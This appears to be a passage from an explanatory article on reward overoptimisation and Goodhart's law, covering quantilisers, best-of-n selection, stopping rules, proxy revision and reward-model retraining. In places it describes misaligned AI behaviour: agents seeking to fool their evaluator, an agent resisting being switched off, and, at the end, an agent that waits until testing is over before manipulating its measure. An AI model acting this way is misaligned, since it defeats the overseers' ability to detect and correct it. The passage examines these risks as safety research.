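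The measured gains are consistent with this argument. Length was an unusually good target for correction because it accounted for most of the reward gained on two of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, so correcting it could improve the results even though it addressed only one fault. Later corrections may achieve less if the remaining faults are rarer and more varied. The objection applies less to ensembles, because they can catch many faults that nobody has identified, but optimisation can still exploit the errors their members share.

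The substitute fault may also be harder to notice than the original, since anyone can see that answers have doubled in length. If a length correction led a model to make the same empty claims more concisely and confidently, a developer who tracked only average length would think the problem was solved. None of the length experiments measured how often this happened.

These researchers used different models, data and judges, so it is impossible to rank their methods by the size of the gains. Most of the language models had between one and eight billion parameters, and a more capable model might find the remaining faults sooner. A developer also has no direct way to tell whether a correction has removed one in ten kinds of fault or nine in ten, because the faults are so rare that they hardly affect an ordinary accuracy test.

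## Is it safer to optimise less, or to keep revising the proxy?

Developers who cannot find every fault in a proxy can still decide how hard to optimise it. The *siren worlds* thought experiment, from 2014, is a general argument against optimising too hard. Imagine that people could inspect every possible future and bring about the one they liked best. An evil superintelligence that could only propose futures for approval would design one that passed every inspection but hid suffering where nobody would look. Such a future is possible even if nobody designs it, so an exhaustive search would find it anyway. Adding more inspections doesn't solve the problem, because the search then favours futures that pass those too.

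The size of the search therefore matters. Suppose that one future in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive, and that a deceptive future always scores higher than an acceptable one. If people draw futures at random and keep the highest scorer, the chances are:

| Futures drawn | Chance of at least one acceptable future | Chance of at least one deceptive future |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 10% | negligible |
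| 10¹⁰¹ | over 99.99% | negligible |
| 10¹¹⁸ | almost certain | 1% |
| 10¹²⁰ | almost certain | 63% |
| 10¹²¹ | almost certain | over 99.99% |

Searching between about 10¹⁰¹ and 10¹¹⁸ futures would probably end well, but nobody knows the real rates, so the safe range could lie elsewhere or not exist. A simpler rule is to accept the first future that passes inspection, which would be deceptive only about once in 10²⁰ times. This is a form of *satisficing*, accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

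People pick the highest-scoring future rather than a random one, so a large search can be more dangerous than a small one even if both contain acceptable and deceptive futures in the same proportion. The argument is more open to the objection that the best-looking future need not be worse than average just because it differs from the best one. If score and value were unrelated among the futures that pass inspection, the top scorer would be as good, on average, as any other. The argument therefore assumes that deceptive futures outscore honest ones. This is plausible, because a future that only has to look good has an advantage over one that also has to be good.

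People could also limit the search to realistic futures. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about real policies lead to only about 33 million futures. These are unlikely to include a deceptive one unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI system that itself optimises for passing inspection. This limits the risk more because people chose the decisions with their own values in mind than because there are few futures.

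### Choosing at random from the best of a trusted set

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*, which turns this idea into a procedure. The quantiliser starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as a person doing the same job. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its probability under D. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose the action with the highest proxy score among those the person might take.

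The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D, and their new probabilities must add up to 1. Each one's probability is therefore D(a)/q, and every other action's is zero. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to D. No action's probability ever exceeds D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does and the proxy misses, and suppose that it is never negative. Writing Q for the quantiliser's distribution,

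Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

A quantiliser's expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted source. If the trusted source would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000. With q = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the probability of disaster is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

This works even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The chosen apple will probably be good, even if nobody has checked any of them.

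Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's proof that no other rule gives a stronger guarantee under these assumptions. If a rule makes an action 1,000 times as likely as it was under D, the expected harm could also be 1,000 times as large, because all the hidden harm might be in that action. Among rules that limit every action to a given multiple of its probability under D, the quantiliser has the highest average proxy score. A rule that subtracts a penalty for unusual actions and then always picks the highest-scoring one has no useful guarantee, because it may make a very rare action certain.

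Best-of-n offers a similar guarantee, since it never makes an output more than n times as likely. The two methods can be compared on the earlier example, in which one option in 10,000 has a proxy score of 20 and a true value of −1:

| Most that any option's probability can be multiplied by | Average U, best-of-n | Average U, quantiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.75 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 2.06 |
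| 10,000 | 0.37 | −1.00 |

The quantiliser does slightly better at the first two levels because it draws only from the top fraction, while the best of n drafts sometimes falls below it. At 10,000, the top fraction consists entirely of faulty options, so the quantiliser always returns one, whereas best-of-n does so only when its drafts include one. The quantiliser has the best available worst-case guarantee, but choosing q badly can be as harmful as choosing n badly.

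### What the guarantee depends on

The best value of q depends on how much hidden harm the trusted source does. Suppose that the source's proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that a developer chooses q to maximise the average score minus the largest possible hidden harm. If the source's hidden harm averages 0.01 points, the best q is about 3%. If it averages 0.1 points, the best q is about 18%, and if it averages 1 point, about 82%, which is close to imitation. The developer cannot measure this harm with the proxy, because it is what the proxy misses.

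The guarantee also assumes that actions may be worse than the proxy suggests but not better. Carey extends it to cases where they can be better by up to a fixed amount, but this weakens the guarantee, because hidden benefits in some of the person's actions can offset large hidden harms in others. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this last case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, where a single action can have complicated effects far into the future. On that view, quantilisers suit narrower tasks in which doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

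The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten consecutive steps and a person would take each one 10% of the time, so the chance of a person taking all ten is one in ten billion. If the proxy ranks each step highest, an agent that quantilises every decision separately with q = 0.1 takes all ten with certainty. An agent that quantilised whole plans with the same q would follow this plan with a probability of at most one in a billion, but it would need a trusted distribution over whole plans. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games.

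Another problem with a satisficing agent is that it might build a second agent that maximises the score, since this can be a very effective way to get a good enough result. According to MIRI, a quantiliser is less likely to do this, provided that the trusted source would rarely do it.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although its true score depended on how far it travelled and how long it stayed up. The other two were a car that had to climb a hill and a pinball game with a known exploit. Carey trained the quantilisers to imitate only the best-scoring human attempts. In all three tasks, they achieved a higher true score than agents trained to maximise the proxy. But the only quantiliser that clearly beat plain imitation was the one that imitated the top 1% of attempts at the hopping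 task, where the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply. In the pinball game, where it does, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey suggests that theory and practice differed because the agents learned from a sample of human attempts, not the full distribution, and only approximated the quantiliser they were meant to copy.

For a chatbot that gives single answers, a developer can approximate a quantiliser by generating 1,000 answers and picking one at random from the ten highest-scoring. Directly training a model to behave this way is harder, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

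*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limit because it restricts all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. It also describes a more selective limit, *myopic* training, which never adjusts the agent based on outcomes beyond a short horizon. The agent then has no incentive to learn elaborate plans whose rewards come later. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues, who combined myopic training with an overseer's approval of the agent's actions and avoided multi-step reward hacking, including in a programming task. The agent could still exploit a fault that takes only one step to exploit.

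### Choosing the size of the search

A developer with some trustworthy ratings can choose n by experiment. In the rare-fault example, a rough calculation suggests that it takes about 160 ratings at each setting to distinguish the results of 100 drafts from those of 1,000, and many developers could collect that many. But the raters must be able to recognise a faulty answer. If they score faulty answers highly, as the proxy does, the ratings will keep rising with n.

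Instead of always taking the top draft, the developer can also hedge, for example by picking each draft with probability proportional to exp(V/T), where a larger T makes the choice more random. In the three-answer example from the start, 1,000 drafts contain on average one copy of the bad answer C and about 500 each of A and B. Always taking the top draft gives an average true value of 3.6. With T = 1, the developer picks C only about 1% of the time, and the average rises to 7.4. Taking the top draft of eight gives 7.9 and takes far less compute.

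With enough drafts, softening the choice produces almost the same distribution as a KL penalty with β = T, so it fails in the same way when an error is large enough. If C had a proxy score of 20, a single copy would still be chosen almost every time. Limiting n protects against errors of any size as long as they are rare, while softening the choice protects against more common but moderate errors, so it makes sense to use both. However, neither n nor T can be set well without some knowledge of the errors.

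### Stopping training before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward rises and then falls during training, and uses this explanation to decide when to stop. As in Skalse and colleagues' work, policies are points in a space of action frequencies, and rewards are arrows that point towards higher scores. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random.

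Suppose that the proxy's arrow points due north and the true reward's arrow points 60° east of north, and both have length 1. Training starts inside the solid and moves north. Each unit of distance raises the proxy reward by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. Eventually training reaches a wall and slides along it. If the wall runs 60° west of north, each further unit raises the proxy reward by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. The true reward starts to fall because the wall forces training to change direction, even though both arrows stay fixed.

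A developer doesn't know where the true arrow points, but may know that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true reward might fall once

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

and their rule is to stop just before this happens. With θ = 60°, the threshold is 0.87. Training continues while it moves north, where the gain is 1, and stops at the wall, where it would be 0.5. If the wall ran only 20° west of north, the gain would be 0.94 and training could safely go on.

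The rule is deliberately designed for the worst case. If the true arrow pointed 60° west of north instead, sliding along the first wall would raise the true reward as fast as possible, and stopping would give up that gain. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 squares a side. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and never fell with it, but agents using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend the rule only where avoiding a decline is essential.

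Readers of a blog post about the work, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, raised the more basic objection that, in the usual examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy is roughly right in familiar conditions and completely wrong in new ones, as in the cobra story, rather than slightly wrong everywhere. One of the researchers replied that the angle counts all situations and actions equally, not just the common ones, so two rewards that agree only in familiar conditions can have a large angle between them. This answers the objection to the theorem, but developers who estimate the angle from ordinary behaviour will get too small a value, and the rule may then give no protection at all. Another reader doubted that the training of language models resembles the steady climb in the theory.

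The stopping rule could be more useful as a signal to collect information than as a permanent end to training. Karwowski and colleagues suggest alternating between training and learning more about the true reward, so that developers ask for new judgements when the existing ones no longer show which changes would be improvements.

### Should an agent aim at a score at all?

The methods described so far give the agent a score to raise, then limit how far it optimises that score. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* argues for putting considerably more effort into designs that don't maximise any objective function. The project it describes avoids the concept of a utility function altogether.

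A related argument concerns what an agent aims at. One builder wants to build a sound house, and another wants the inspector's approval. They behave alike while the inspector judges correctly. But if there is a way to fool the inspector, the second builder has a reason to look for it. The first doesn't, because fooling the inspector wouldn't make the house sound. On this argument, developers who build the second kind of agent create an adversary, and their evaluator has to withstand everything the agent can think of. They should try to build the first kind instead, even if they still use an evaluator to train it.

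One reply is that the first builder also has to compare plans, and will tend to choose plans whose soundness it has overestimated. This is the optimizer's curse again, though caring about the house, and not only about approval, gives a builder a reason to double-check a suspiciously good plan. A reply that seems more serious is that training on the inspector's verdicts rewards both builders equally when the inspector is right and favours the second when the inspector is wrong, so nobody can be confident that training will produce the first. Modest goals don't guarantee safety either, because an agent that wants to make only a fixed number of paperclips may still find it useful to stop people from switching it off. The argument does show that a perfect evaluator isn't strictly necessary, but doing without one means solving another problem, which is how to control what an agent learns to want.

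### Updating an incomplete objective

Developers can also optimise hard but keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can ruin what it leaves out, and they examine two ways to avoid this.

The first requires the system to keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was. If the proxy matches people's preferences over the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but there may be no gain at all. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being use 98 of the budget's 100 units at the start. If they cannot change, revenue and engagement cannot both rise, and U stays at 16 when it could reach 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

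In the other, people see the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the system off. Without further assumptions this doesn't help, because a system could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first check, so the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, so it reduces an attribute the proxy omits only when this lets it raise one the proxy includes. They prove that people can then always gain, for a short distance, by choosing a proxy of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the change in U per unit of budget.

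At the start of the recommender example, those attributes are revenue and engagement, so the designers' proxy is the right one. It remains right until U peaks at 20, and designers who check then can stop at the best possible state. If they first check when U has fallen back to 16, they have gained nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee therefore requires a limit on how fast the system may change the world between checks.

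Combining the two methods works better than either alone. At each step, people choose the most and the least sensitive attributes, let the system trade one against the other, and hold everything else fixed. In the example, the system first balances revenue against diversity, which brings both to 5 and raises U from 16 to 18. It then does the same for engagement and well-being, which raises U to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state if U has no increasing returns, the budget has a suitable shape, and both are smooth.

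The result shows that people don't need a complete objective in advance. But they must know at each step which attributes matter most, and the system must be able to optimise them. The designers left well-being out because it was extremely hard to measure, and revising the proxy doesn't make it easier to measure. The system must also not interfere with the revisions, a condition that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as key to the solution.

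### Retraining the reward model in rounds

For a learned proxy, revision means collecting fresh comparisons of the optimised model's answers and training a new reward model on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit from its formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If developers divide the distance d into k equal rounds, each round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the gold score. The k rounds together give

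R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

so retraining adds b d log k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, the results are:

| Rounds | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 11.2 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.7 points. With these values of a and b, a single round scores at most about 5.0, so four rounds do better than a single round stopped at any point.

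The formula cannot hold for every number of rounds, because it predicts that dividing the same distance into more rounds raises the gold score without limit. It predicts this because its slope is infinite at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues already doubted it. They expect it to fail when the rounds become too short, but they don't know how short that is.

The table also depends on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that distances add up from round to round, which is roughly how the KL divergence grew in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The second is that a and b stay the same for every new reward model. This is hard to satisfy, since it probably requires a full set of new comparisons each time. If a developer splits 90,000 comparisons over four rounds, each reward model learns from far fewer, and in the same experiments less data led to lower gold scores and more overoptimisation. Later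 answers may also be harder to judge than early ones. Gao and colleagues left the experiment to future work, so the table is a prediction.

Even if the prediction is right, retraining doesn't correct the raters' consistent mistakes, because each new reward model learns them again. Retraining also depends on the faults showing up while people are still collecting comparisons. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an adversary has no reason to start manipulating a measure until testing is over. An agent that waited in this way would give its developers no bad answers to label.
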